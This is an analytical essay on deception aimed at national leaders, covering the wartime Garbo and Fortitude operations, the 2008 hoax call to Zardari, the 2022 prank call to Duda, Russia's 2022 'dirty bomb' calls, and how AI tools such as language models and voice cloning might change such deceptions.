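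Garbo's message therefore did not create the belief in a second landing, but it may have changed the decision. Hitler's headquarters already held that belief on 8 June and authorised the reinforcements anyway, so something in the next two days made the risk at Calais look worse. Garbo's message is a strong candidate because it arrived at the right time, came from a source Berlin trusted, and argued for exactly this conclusion. But Brutus and the fake radio traffic supported the same conclusion, and the officer's note suggests that headquarters read the message as confirmation. The safest judgment is that years of deception sustained German fears of a landing at Calais and that Garbo's message probably helped to change one urgent decision.

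The Germans could have been more suspicious of the transmission's length. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, on a blog sceptical of the official histories, quotes Nigel West's figure of 122 minutes. It also quotes Terry Crowdy, who points out that British agents in occupied Europe had orders to stay on the air for less than five minutes to avoid detection. A real spy broadcasting from London for two hours should have expected to be caught, but his controllers apparently did not ask why he wasn't.

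### Using a belief the target already holds

It is generally easier to get an opponent to keep a belief than to change it, a central lesson known as Magruder's principle in a CIA study of deception maxims. The Allies knew from decrypts that Hitler expected the invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, and they built Fortitude South around that expectation, which was the weak link in his "filter" in the terms of reflexive control.

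As with the action threshold, much depends on what the leader already believes. In an invented example, a report is five times as likely to arrive if a second landing is coming as if it is not. That report should raise a leader's estimate of the chance of a second landing from 60% to 88%, but from 5% to only 21%. Hitler's belief was also hard to disprove, because he had predicted that the first attack would be a decoy, and even a huge landing in Normandy was consistent with that.

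The Allies had tried something similar in 1943 with much less success. Operation Starkey threatened the French coast near Boulogne to draw out the German air force, but the Germans barely responded. Garbo's network took part by presenting a British armoured division with a panda badge as a likely invasion force. The Germans took a lively interest in the division, perhaps, MI5 suggests, because "panda" sounded like "panzer". They were ready to believe in the unit, but the operation was still not credible because an invasion of France that year was obviously improbable.

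Experienced deceivers can be fooled by the same method. Whaley notes that a campaign he calls flimsy kept the British expecting a German invasion of England for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it. They had good reason to fear an invasion, and relaxing too early would have been dangerous.

Whaley thought the best deception leaves the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." Confusing the enemy with many possibilities works less well, because he may still guess correctly. Whaley found some warning of the real attack in every case he studied. The victims generally had true information, and a successful deceiver gave them a reason to misinterpret it.

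### How often deception produced surprise

Whaley searched published histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 and found 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception at the start of a war, campaign or major battle. Of the 67 he tabulated, the attacker used deception and achieved surprise in 49, achieved surprise without deception in 11, and tried deception but failed to achieve surprise in 7. Attackers who used deception therefore achieved surprise in 49 of 56 cases, or 88%.

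That rate is probably too high. Whaley could include only deceptions that historians had identified, and attempts that the enemy ignored may be missing from the history books. His search also favoured successful deceptions, because he looked closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, as he explains in an introduction to the 2007 reprint. He also finished the work shortly before the British and American governments began to open their secret files on wartime deception.

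The figures also cannot prove that deception caused the surprise. Whaley points out that generals who think deceptively might share some other quality that wins battles. For comparison, he added 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception, but he warned that this group was far too small to represent all such operations.

Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30–53% of operations, where earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. He measured how often commanders use deception rather than how often it works, but the gap shows how much the choice of cases can inflate an estimate.

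False alarms lead a defender to expect that nothing will happen. By Whaley's count, the attacker achieved surprise in 17 of 20 operations that followed false alarms (85%) and in 85 of 143 that did not (59%). Twenty cases is a small sample, and the same selection problems apply. In at least five of the 17, some of the earlier warnings had been genuine but the enemy had postponed the attack, so good sources lost credibility just before they gave their final, correct warning.

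### What AI makes cheaper

AI would save the most labour on the writing. MI5 describes keeping Garbo's network consistent as enormously complex. A language model could quickly draft 600,000 words in 27 voices while keeping track of what each invented person had said. It could also search decades of a leader's speeches and interviews for beliefs worth exploiting, which would work best on a leader who talks a lot in public.

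The Germans' trust in Garbo would be harder to reproduce. His reports passed for good intelligence because some of them were true, and the Twenty Committee had real military secrets to give him. A private group with a language model has no such secrets. Building a record of accuracy also takes time, however fast the sender can write. AI can help an impostor avoid that work by imitating someone the target already trusts, but a call to the real person can expose the imitation, whereas Garbo's deception had to last for years.

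A manipulator today would also find it harder to control what a leader hears. The Germans had no independent agents in Britain to contradict Garbo, while a president today can consult satellite images, allied governments and the press. AI can produce many sources that seem independent and agree with one another, but it does not remove the genuine ones.

Feedback depends on access to the target's private communications. AI may help a state break into them and sort what it finds, and a simulation of the leader might be a rough substitute for that access. But a hoaxer with a cloned voice usually can't read the target's messages as Bletchley Park did. He may hear a minister sound convinced on the phone and never learn that her staff checked the number afterwards.

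## Hoax calls to presidents: Pakistan in 2008, Poland in 2022

In November 2008, a hoax caller frightened the government of Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state. In November 2022, Russian pranksters questioned the president of Poland, a NATO member, on the night a missile fell on the country. Both deceptions worked because staff connected an impostor to a president in the middle of a crisis. Neither required the resources of Fortitude, which needed an invented army, a ring of double agents and codebreakers who could read German messages. No report suggests that AI played a part in either call.

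### The call to Zardari

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, attacked two luxury hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai. They killed 172 people over three days, according to *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012), a study of how American officials handled the aftermath. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, and they had already sent their armies to the border after Pakistani militants attacked India's parliament in 2001. Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, led a new and inexperienced civilian government.

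The Pakistani newspaper Dawn broke the story of the call in early December. Late on Friday 28 November, a man rang the presidency and introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. The rules required staff to write down the number and the message, consult Pakistan's foreign ministry, involve the high commission and then ring back. Because of the tension over Mumbai, senior members of Zardari's staff skipped these steps and transferred the call. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved immediately against the people India held responsible.

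Many in the presidency concluded that India was preparing for war. Officials advised Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani to return from Lahore at once, and the air force went on its highest alert. By Saturday morning its jets were patrolling over Islamabad and Rawalpindi with live ammunition. That afternoon, security officials told a few journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. Calm returned late on Saturday, about a day after the call. A diplomat who knew of the exchanges told Reuters that Dawn's report was true, according to RFE/RL.

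It is less clear how far the alert went. General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, the army chief, told the American ambassador on 1 December that the military had not raised its alert levels, according to a leaked embassy cable reproduced by the New Zealand site Scoop. The embassy had reports of some steps to increase readiness, but no sign of troops moving towards India. Kayani had reason to play down the episode. The officials who briefed journalists wanted foreign governments to restrain India, which gave them a motive to exaggerate it.

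The threat was believable because India was considering force. The former Indian diplomat Ajay Bisaria, in *Pakistan foreign minister was in Delhi on 26/11*, describes a meeting after the attacks at which India's top foreign ministry official, Shivshankar Menon, suggested hitting Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters with a cruise missile. Mukherjee, visibly startled, cleaned his glasses and ended the meeting. Zardari could not know about this discussion. At a calmer time he would probably have wondered why a foreign minister would call a head of state to threaten war, but two days into the Mumbai siege he had been expecting something like it.

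### Checking with the real minister

Someone claiming to be Mukherjee also tried to call Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American checks stopped him. According to Nayak and Krepon, the man who called Zardari also tried to reach President George W. Bush through the White House switchboard, which did not connect him.

Pakistani officials were meanwhile appealing to the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Rice, who was at Camp David, tried to phone Mukherjee, but her staff could not find him. For a while his absence made the hoax more convincing, and she began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was about to attack. When they finally spoke, he told her that he was in his constituency, far from Delhi, and asked whether he would be there if he were planning a war.

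Dawn reported that Rice called in the middle of the night in India. Nayak and Krepon say she was about to go for a walk with the First Lady on Saturday, which would put the call on Saturday evening or later in India. If they are right, most of a day passed between the hoax and the conversation that exposed it.

The Indian government then contradicted its own denial. On 1 December Gaitri Kumar, a senior foreign ministry official responsible for the Americas, told an American diplomat that Mukherjee had called Zardari. Later that day India's national security adviser told the ambassador that no such call had taken place. Kumar corrected her account on 3 December. The embassy's cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), offers a plausible reason for her mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared talking points in case Zardari called the Indian prime minister and Mukherjee had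 to take the call, and Kumar had probably inferred from them that Mukherjee and Zardari had spoken. Checking with the supposed caller's own ministry was sensible, but it produced a false confirmation. The mistake was odd, as The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* points out, because the ministry had known since at least 29 November that an impostor had been calling the State Department.

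Zardari did not accept the denial. The Indian television interviewer Karan Thapar describes in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011) how he became an unofficial go-between. On 29 November, after an interview, Zardari told him to advise India's foreign minister not to ring people up and threaten them. The next day India's high commissioner in Islamabad asked Thapar to phone Zardari and assure him that the caller had been someone else. Zardari chuckled and said it was no hoax, because his staff had noted the number and it was said to be in the Indian foreign ministry. He added that the matter was closed.

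### The genuine call the same evening

Mukherjee did speak to one Pakistani leader by phone on 28 November, the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, who was visiting India. Accounts of the conversation differ widely. According to Dawn, Mukherjee told Rice it had been cordial, and Qureshi told reporters much the same. Kumar said that Mukherjee had read out prepared points containing no threats. But in Rice's memoir, as quoted in NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, Mukherjee told her that he had sternly said Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war", and that Qureshi had taken this the wrong way. In Bisaria's version, Mukherjee sounded furious, told Qureshi to leave India immediately and offered him an official aircraft. Bisaria dates the call to 27 November, a day earlier than Mukherjee did.

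This makes it harder to say what the hoax caused. Early on 29 November a Pakistani air force plane fetched Qureshi from Delhi, although he already had a seat on a commercial flight that evening. Dawn presents the plane as a reaction to the hoax, but if Mukherjee had just told Qureshi to go, Pakistan had a reason to send it anyway. Likewise, when Pakistani officials told other governments that India had decided on war, they may have been passing on the impostor's threat, Qureshi's impression of a real threat, or both. The hoax very probably added to the alarm, since Zardari complained of it the next day, but nobody has established how much.

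American officials still thought the fake call was serious. One former White House official told Nayak and Krepon that it "changed everything" and risked letting events get out of control. He also complained that it took attention away from the real issues. Even so, most of the American officials they interviewed considered the Mumbai crisis less dangerous than the India–Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–2002.

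### Who made the call

Pakistan's government insisted at first that the call was genuine. Its information minister, Sherry Rehman, said that it came from "a verified official phone number of the Indian Ministry of External Affairs", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). She did not explicitly name Mukherjee as the caller, but The Washington Times (2008) reported that two unnamed officials did. Dawn reported that staff verified nothing, but both accounts could be true, because someone could have looked up the number afterwards. Confirming that the number belonged to the ministry would not prove that the call came from there, however. Indian officials told the Americans that nobody had called from any of the ministry's numbers and suggested that the caller had manipulated the caller ID.

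Some senior Pakistani officials blamed the call on a mischief-maker inside the Indian ministry. In his official statement of 7 December 2008, Mukherjee attributed the affair to people in Pakistan who wanted to divert attention from the attack on Mumbai.

A year later, Dawn published a different account, in which unnamed investigators said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant India had released in 1999 in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. A Pakistani court had since convicted him of murdering the American journalist Daniel Pearl. The investigators said that Sheikh, using a mobile phone hidden in Hyderabad jail and a SIM card registered in Britain, first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be the president of Pakistan. The Indian operator began checking and told him the minister would be in touch. Sheikh then rang Zardari and General Kayani, posing as Mukherjee,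 and tried to reach Rice.

This account also explains the Delhi number. According to the investigators, the presidency's record of a call from the Indian ministry was genuine, but the Indians were calling to check on the man who had claimed to be President Zardari. In that case, the Pakistanis mistook an Indian security precaution for proof of an Indian threat. The theory fits with the fact that Mukherjee's office had prepared talking points for a call from Zardari, though an office might do that in any crisis. It conflicts with India's statement that no call left the ministry.

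There is independent evidence that Sheikh had the means to carry out the hoax. In December 2008, months before anyone publicly linked him to it, Pakistani officials said he had been running a militant network by phone from his cell, and American officials confirmed his role to The Long War Journal (*Omar Saeed Sheikh plots assassination from Pakistani jail*, 2008). He reportedly also called the former president, Pervez Musharraf, on his personal mobile and told him to get ready to die. Dawn reported that a provincial official told journalists the authorities had seized a phone from Sheikh and that he had made a call abroad.

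The accounts are less consistent on the details. Dawn's investigators said they reached their conclusion within hours and that intelligence agencies raided the jail on the morning of 29 November, finding two phones and more than a dozen SIM cards. Gulf News' *Group that threatened Musharraf dismantled* reported three phones and 18 SIM cards, and linked the search to the threat against Musharraf. Rediff's *Pearl's killer ran terror network from jail* (2008) dated that threat to the second week of November. The Hindu says Sheikh called from a prison in Karachi. This is probably a mistake, since officials moved him there from Hyderabad after finding the phones.

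The timing is the biggest difficulty. If investigators had identified a Pakistani prisoner by 29 November, it is unclear why Zardari told Thapar a day later that the call was no hoax, or why his information minister was still blaming an Indian number the following week. They may not have been told, or they may have preferred blaming India to admitting an embarrassing truth. Or the investigators may have overstated how quickly they solved the case. The military's spokesman said he could not believe the part about Kayani. *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, an article in the Pakistani magazine Newsline, mocked the story but fairly noted in its favour that neither the government nor the army had anything to gain from inventing a tale in which a prisoner fooled both their leaders.

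Sheikh is therefore the best candidate for the caller, but the evidence is the word of anonymous investigators. They told Dawn that the matter had gone into secret files, and they produced no call records or recording. Dawn could not establish whether he acted alone or on instructions from Lashkar-e-Taiba's leaders. Bisaria allows that he may have been trying to relieve his boredom. In December 2010, The Diplomat's *WikiLeaks on 26/11 Attack* (2010) still reported that Mukherjee had apparently threatened Zardari with war.

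### The false Macron

On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile barrage against Ukraine, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. For some hours it looked as though Russia might have struck a NATO member. Later investigations found that the missile most likely came from Ukraine's air defences.

That night Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, took a call from a man he believed to be Emmanuel Macron, the president of France. Duda's office confirmed that the call came on the night of the strike, and in the recording Duda mentions having already spoken to NATO's secretary general and to President Joe Biden. Notes from Poland's *Polish president duped by prankster pretending to be Macron in call* (2022) puts the first of those conversations at about 10 p.m. and the second shortly afterwards, so the hoax call came late in the evening at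 the earliest.

The callers were Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, known as Vovan and Lexus, who call politicians and celebrities under false names and publish the recordings. They often target people who criticize Russia. The pair deny accusations that they work with the Kremlin. In 2019 they fooled Macron himself by posing as Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In the 2022 call, one of them spoke English in an attempted French accent for about seven and a half minutes.

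Duda told him that a Russian-made missile had certainly caused the explosion but that nobody knew who had fired it. He said Biden did not blame Russia, while Zelenskyy was absolutely sure Russia was responsible. He said Poland might ask for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, but he was not talking about Article 5, which commits members to respond to an armed attack on any of them. Asked what he would do if the missile proved to be Russian, he said he would look for a common solution with his allies. "Emmanuel, believe me, I am extra careful," he said. "I don't blame Russians."

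Much of this matched what Poland, the United States and Ukraine were saying in public. But a private assurance is more credible than a public one, because a leader has less reason to pose. A Russian official listening that night would have learned that Poland's president was anxious to avoid a war and that Biden and Zelenskyy disagreed about the missile. The president's wish to avoid war might have calmed Moscow, but Russia could have exploited the disagreement. There is no public evidence that the pranksters passed anything on before they posted the recording on 22 November.

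The false Macron also tried to widen the disagreement. Near the end he said that he was tired of both Biden and Zelenskyy, "especially Volodymyr". Duda abruptly thanked him and ended the call. His office said the caller's unusual way of conducting the conversation had made him suspect a fraud. The recording is consistent with that, but Duda had already answered all the important questions by then.

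Duda's office said only that the false Macron "was connected" during a series of calls with heads of state and government, according to TVN24's *President Duda spoke with Russian prankster for over 7 mins*. A call from Paris would have looked like another of these calls. The office said it was investigating with the security services. Press reports from that week give no further explanation of how the pranksters got through and mention no change in procedure.

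Poland should already have made changes after July 2020, when the same pair reached Duda by posing as António Guterres, the secretary general of the United Nations. The Moscow Times' *Russian pranksters trick newly re-elected Polish president* reported that Polish investigators looked into an official at Poland's UN mission who had allegedly authorised that call. Two people lost their jobs, according to Polskie Radio's *Two fired over hoax phone call to Polish president*. Any other steps Warsaw took did not stop the two men from getting through again in 2022, on a far more dangerous night.

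### Alarm, disclosure and the cloned voice

The man who called Zardari wanted to cause alarm, while the men who called Duda wanted information. A caller who wants to cause alarm has to be convincing for only a few minutes, because officials then spread the fear for him, as Pakistan's did when they called half a dozen capitals. But a quick call to the real minister can still undo most of the damage. A caller who wants information has to keep the target talking, and every question is another chance to give himself away. Calling the real Macron at midnight would have told Duda that he had been fooled, but the callers would still have had the information he gave them.

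Voice-cloning software would have helped the second kind of caller more. Duda knew Macron, and a perfect imitation would have removed the risk of a bad accent. In 2020, Duda had found a hoax caller's voice "very similar" to Guterres's, though the caller used no AI. He grew suspicious only when the caller pronounced the name of a Polish vodka better than the real Guterres did. A clone might have hidden a clue like that, but it would not have disguised the remark about being tired of Zelenskyy, which was out of character for Macron.

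The caller's voice probably mattered little in Zardari's case. According to Kumar, Mukherjee had never spoken to him by phone, and the two had last talked in person in May, so Zardari had little to compare the voice with. A voice clone would have been more useful afterwards. If Pakistani officials could have played Rice a recording that sounded exactly like Mukherjee, his denial would have been harder to believe, especially while his own ministry was confirming the call. Later AI impersonations, including those that targeted Senator Ben Cardin and those that posed as Marco Rubio, showed that the technology also lets people with no gift for mimicry try the same thing.

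Voice cloning would not have changed how either impostor got through. A clone of Mukherjee's voice does not help a caller if the operator takes a message and calls Mukherjee's office back. In 2008 the State Department's staff kept the false Mukherjee from reaching Rice with ordinary checks on who was calling, and those checks would have worked just as well if he had sounded exactly like the minister.

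## Russia's "dirty bomb" calls to defence ministers, October 2022

On 23 October 2022, about three weeks before the pranksters reached Duda, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his counterparts in the United States, Britain, France and Turkey. Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was preparing to set off a "dirty bomb" on its own territory and blame Moscow. Unlike in the Duda call, the caller was genuine, so ringing back to confirm his identity would not have exposed the false claim. There is no good evidence that AI played any part.

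A dirty bomb is an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material, which the blast scatters over the surrounding area. *A Dirty Bomb Is Not a Nuclear Bomb* (MacDonald, 2022) explains that it causes no nuclear explosion. Pavel Podvig of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told PBS that such a bomb is not an efficient way to spread radioactive material. Its purpose is to create fear and uncertainty, and he thought it had already partly succeeded because people were worrying about it.

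Russia was losing ground when Shoigu called. *Six Days in October*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukraine's army had broken through in the Kharkiv region in September. In the south, it was threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro river, on land that President Vladimir Putin had claimed for Russia on 30 September. The Russians began retreating from parts of the Kherson region on 21 October, according to Defense One's *Today's D Brief* (2022), and it was unclear whether they could cross the river in good order.

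US officials already feared that Russia might use nuclear weapons. American intelligence had intercepted Russian military conversations about using them and put the likelihood of their use that autumn at "fifty percent or higher", though Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis*, includes this figure among much that remains contested. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, also spoke to Shoigu on 21 October. The National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinionated blog post that draws on the journalist Bob Woodward's book *War*, says Austin told Shoigu that Washington knew Russia was considering a tactical nuclear strike, and Shoigu replied that he did not take kindly to threats. If that is accurate, the dirty bomb claim came two days after an American accusation and may have been partly a reply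 to it.

### From the first call to the last warning

The state news agency RIA Novosti published the story on Sunday morning, before Shoigu called the four ministers. Meduza's *Shoigu calls his counterparts in the west to accuse Ukraine* reports that the agency cited "credible sources in various countries" and said Kyiv was talking to Britain about obtaining components of nuclear weapons. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23* (Clark, 2022) notes that Russia's official summaries of the calls differed. The summary of the call to Austin did not mention a dirty bomb.

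In a joint statement the same day, the United States, Britain and France called the allegations "transparently false" and warned Russia not to use them as a pretext for escalation. Of the four governments, Turkey came closest to repeating Russia's claim. Its defence ministry said both ministers had noted the need for foresight in the face of a possible false-flag attack, meaning one staged to look like someone else's work.

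On Monday the chief of Russia's general staff, Valery Gerasimov, called his American and British counterparts. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022), General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's radiological defence forces, said two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build the bomb and had reached the "final stage". He also said Russian troops were preparing to operate on contaminated ground. Hennigan (2022) reported that this raised new fears in Washington that Putin was about to escalate. In a letter to the UN Security Council, Russia named the two sites as an ore-processing plant in the Dnipropetrovsk region and a nuclear research institute in Kyiv.

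On Tuesday, President Joe Biden said he didn't know whether Russia was preparing a false-flag attack. The next day Putin oversaw an exercise that simulated a massive nuclear strike and included launches of a submarine missile and an intercontinental missile. Vox's *What to expect after Russia’s latest escalatory nuclear rhetoric* (2022) pointed out that Russia held the exercise every year and had notified the Pentagon. NATO had begun its own nuclear exercise on 17 October.

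Shoigu also called India and China on Wednesday. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. Meanwhile, Russian state media published a new version of the alleged plot, involving a fake Iskander missile. Trevithick (2022), in *Russian Media Floats Batshit Fake Iskander Missile Dirty Bomb Claim*, described this version as completely unsubstantiated.

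On Thursday Putin repeated the accusation at a conference in Russia but said his country had no political or military reason to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. A Russian diplomat at the UN gave the last explicit warning on Friday 28 October, and the coordinated campaign stopped, though individual officials continued for a while. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* cites a statement from the ambassador in Washington as late as 8 November.

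### Five explanations

CSIS lists five possible explanations for the calls: preparing for nuclear use, coercing Ukraine and its backers, acting on a sincere belief, rallying Russians at home, and distracting from something else. Several could be true at once. CSIS considers the evidence stronger for preparation and sincere belief than for coercion.

According to the preparation theory, Putin was considering a nuclear strike, or had decided on one, and wanted an excuse. The intercepted conversations and Kirillov's remarks about contaminated ground support this. But Clark argued at the time that Russian doctrine did not require a further event to justify using nuclear weapons. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, dismisses most of the 135 Russian "nuclear threats" that journalists counted and singles out late September to early October 2022, before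 Shoigu's calls, as an exception. The theory also assumes that Russia is most dangerous when it retreats, which *Why Russia is more likely to go nuclear in Ukraine if it's winning* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) disputes.

CSIS doubts the coercion theory because the campaign contained no clear threats or demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces. The lack of movement is at least as strong a reason to doubt that Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons, though a government might invent its excuse before moving any weapons. The lack of demands is easy to explain, because Russian officials had been saying since September that supplying long-range missiles to Ukraine would cross a "red line", so Western ministers already knew what Moscow wanted. Leaving targets to draw the conclusion themselves would also fit reflexive control. Clark thought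 Shoigu was trying to slow or suspend Western aid and perhaps divide NATO.

Sincere belief would explain why Russia took the matter to the UN, India and China, where it risked embarrassment. But a long series of similar stories counts against that explanation. CEPA, another think tank, recalls Russian claims that Ukraine was building nuclear weapons, preparing to spray biological agents over Russia and planning attacks on its own nuclear plants. *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes photos with grammatical errors that native Ukrainian speakers would be unlikely to make, and a February 2022 newspaper article that treated Ukraine's request to NATO for protective clothing and gloves as evidence of a coming man-made disaster.

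If somebody forged those photos, somebody in Russia knew the story was false, but Putin may not have known. A leader whose services have spent months producing evidence of a plot may come to believe the plot is real. If that happened to Putin, his own decision chain had misled him, and the calls passed the error on to other governments.

The story was also useful within Russia. Commentators on Russian state television had spent months preparing viewers for the harshest measures against Ukraine, and the Wilson Center treats the dirty bomb accusation as an important part of that effort. Television could have carried the story without the calls to defence ministers, but the calls made it look more serious. Some analysts quoted in AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) saw the claims as only a distraction, and the retreat was the obvious thing for Russia to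 distract from.

On the public evidence, Russia is at least as likely to have made the calls to coerce other governments as to prepare for a strike, and it is hard to rule out that Russian officials sincerely believed the dirty bomb claim. Only Russian records could establish why the calls were made.

### Was it meant to protect the retreat?

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets argues that Putin wanted to justify a possible tactical nuclear strike in advance, according to a summary by the magazine's editor, Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*. In her account, this would intimidate Ukraine and its allies into not destroying the 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops who were trying, clumsily at first, to withdraw across the Dnipro. A newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports her view that the world came very close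 to a second Cuban missile crisis.

The start of the campaign fits her argument well, since the retreat began on the Friday and Shoigu called on the Sunday. The end fits less well, because the coordinated warnings stopped while many Russian soldiers had yet to cross the river. Russia did not complete the withdrawal until the second week of November. Perhaps Moscow thought the fear would last without more calls, or American warnings had made it nervous about continuing. Showing that the campaign protected the troops would require evidence that Ukrainian commanders, or allies advising them, held back because of it. They had other reasons to be careful, including fear of a trap.

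Drollette also says that, according to Sinovets, Putin used "deepfakes and other disinformation" to promote the claim. The evidence for deepfakes is thin. The Bulletin's newsletter describes the same article without mentioning them, Clark and Meduza reported none on the day of the calls, and CSIS's chronology of the six days includes none. The campaign relied on officials speaking in their own names, an anonymous news story and a letter to the UN. Fakes such as a suspicious photo or an invented missile plot do not require AI. Unless someone identifies a specific recording or image and shows how it was made, the episode belongs with the cases in which AI had no known role.

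### Whether the calls changed a decision

The US, British and French governments rejected Russia's claim that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb, and they had good grounds to do so. A senior US military official told reporters that the Ukrainians were not building one and that the Pentagon monitored the question daily, according to The Washington Times (2022). Using a dirty bomb would also have made little military sense for Ukraine, because its forces were advancing and the contamination would have fallen on its own people.

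Ukraine then invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites. EA WorldView quotes the agency as saying that its results so far showed no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials there. The nuclear expert Matthew Bunn rebutted Russia's letter to the UN point by point in the Bulletin. Public rebuttal was unusually easy here because the accused government wanted the truth known and could let inspectors in.

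The rebuttal could not remove the fear, because Western leaders treated the calls as evidence about Russia's intentions. Suppose a president thinks there is a 20% chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon, and that Russia is twice as likely to run a campaign like this one if it is preparing to use one as if it is not. The campaign should raise her estimate to about 33%, even if she believes none of the claims about Ukraine. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lie she does not believe can still bring her closer to her action threshold, so exposing the lie does not stop a sender who wants to frighten her.

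The United States responded cautiously. According to CSIS, it relied almost entirely on statements and private diplomacy, with no bomber patrols or alerts that Moscow might have mistaken for preparations to attack. Washington also encouraged India and China to oppose nuclear use publicly, and American officials later said this had helped to deter Putin. It may have, but the absence of a strike doesn't prove it, because Putin may have been bluffing.

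Some analysts make the larger claim that fear of escalation reduced Western help to Ukraine. The historian Serhii Plokhy believes the bluff worked and slowed deliveries, including of F-16 fighters, according to an interviewer's account of his remarks reported by Euromaidan Press (2026). *The Ladder of Nuclear Escalation* (2024), from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, also says that nuclear blackmail at first stopped or delayed some military support. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* argues that the blackmail constrained aid under Biden but had failed to intimidate President Donald Trump by late 2025.

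These judgments concern years of nuclear threats, and the dirty bomb campaign lasted only six days. Biden had spoken publicly of "Armageddon" on 6 October, before the calls. According to the National Security Desk, the American estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 10% and then to 50% as Russia's position on the battlefield collapsed, so the calls are unlikely to have caused most of the alarm. Governments also had practical reasons to hesitate over fighter jets, such as the time needed to train pilots.

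To isolate the effect of the calls, a historian would need the record of a particular decision, such as one to postpone a missile shipment that officials had favoured before 23 October, with Shoigu's warning among the reasons. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, also lacks verifiable evidence of why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and finds that every major theory of nuclear restraint offers a partial explanation.

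### The residence claim and the accusation against Britain and France

In late December 2025, during peace negotiations, Putin told Trump by phone that Ukrainian drones had attacked one of his residences, in Russia's Novgorod region. Ukraine denied it. Trump told reporters that he had heard about the attack from Putin and was very angry. Within days, American news organisations reported, citing officials, that US intelligence had concluded that Ukraine had not targeted the residence, and Trump later said he did not believe the strike had happened. There is no sign that AI was involved. Unlike Shoigu's claim, which went to defence ministers whose staffs could dismiss it the same afternoon, Putin's went directly to a president, who reacted in public before his intelligence service corrected him. Trump's anger suggests that he believed Putin at first, but does not show that he changed any decision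 because of it.

On 24 February 2026 Russia's foreign intelligence service publicly accused Britain and France of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the plans involved "at minimum, a dirty bomb", which revived RIA Novosti's 2022 story about British nuclear components. French, British and Ukrainian officials quickly rejected the accusation, and France pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such transfers. Liang (2026), in *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims*, notes that, unlike in 2022, no major Russian defeat seemed to have prompted the claim and top officials did not take it up.

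The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Moscow would take the alleged plan into account in peace negotiations, according to Newswav's *Russia may stage a nuclear false flag operation in Ukraine, report warns*. This suggests that the accusation was meant to help Moscow bargain. UNITED24 Media reported that the Institute for the Study of War had raised another possibility, that Russia might cause a radiological incident in Ukraine and blame Kyiv. In 2022 the same institute had thought an imminent false-flag attack unlikely. Russia's defence ministry had made another dirty bomb accusation in December 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia launches new wave of fakes about 'dirty nuclear bomb' in Ukraine* (2025). Each repetition makes the next warning easier to ignore, as false alarms did in the wars Whaley studied.

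## AI forgeries that reached governments, 2022 to 2026

No publicly known AI forgery has caused a military decision, but several have reached people in government, and a few got a reaction. Some impostors contacted officials directly by video call, voice message or text. Other forgers published material that officials later came across or had to respond to. One African leader wrote to President Macron in alarm about a fictitious coup in France.

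It is often unclear whether a forger used AI. Officials and journalists tend to label a fake video call a deepfake before anyone has examined the footage, and in one well-known case they were probably wrong.

### The false mayor of Kyiv

In June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a man posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with the mayors of several European capitals. *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the invitations to Madrid and Budapest came from an email address imitating that of Klitschko's office. Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, took his call on 22 June, suspected nothing, and issued a press release with photos of the call.

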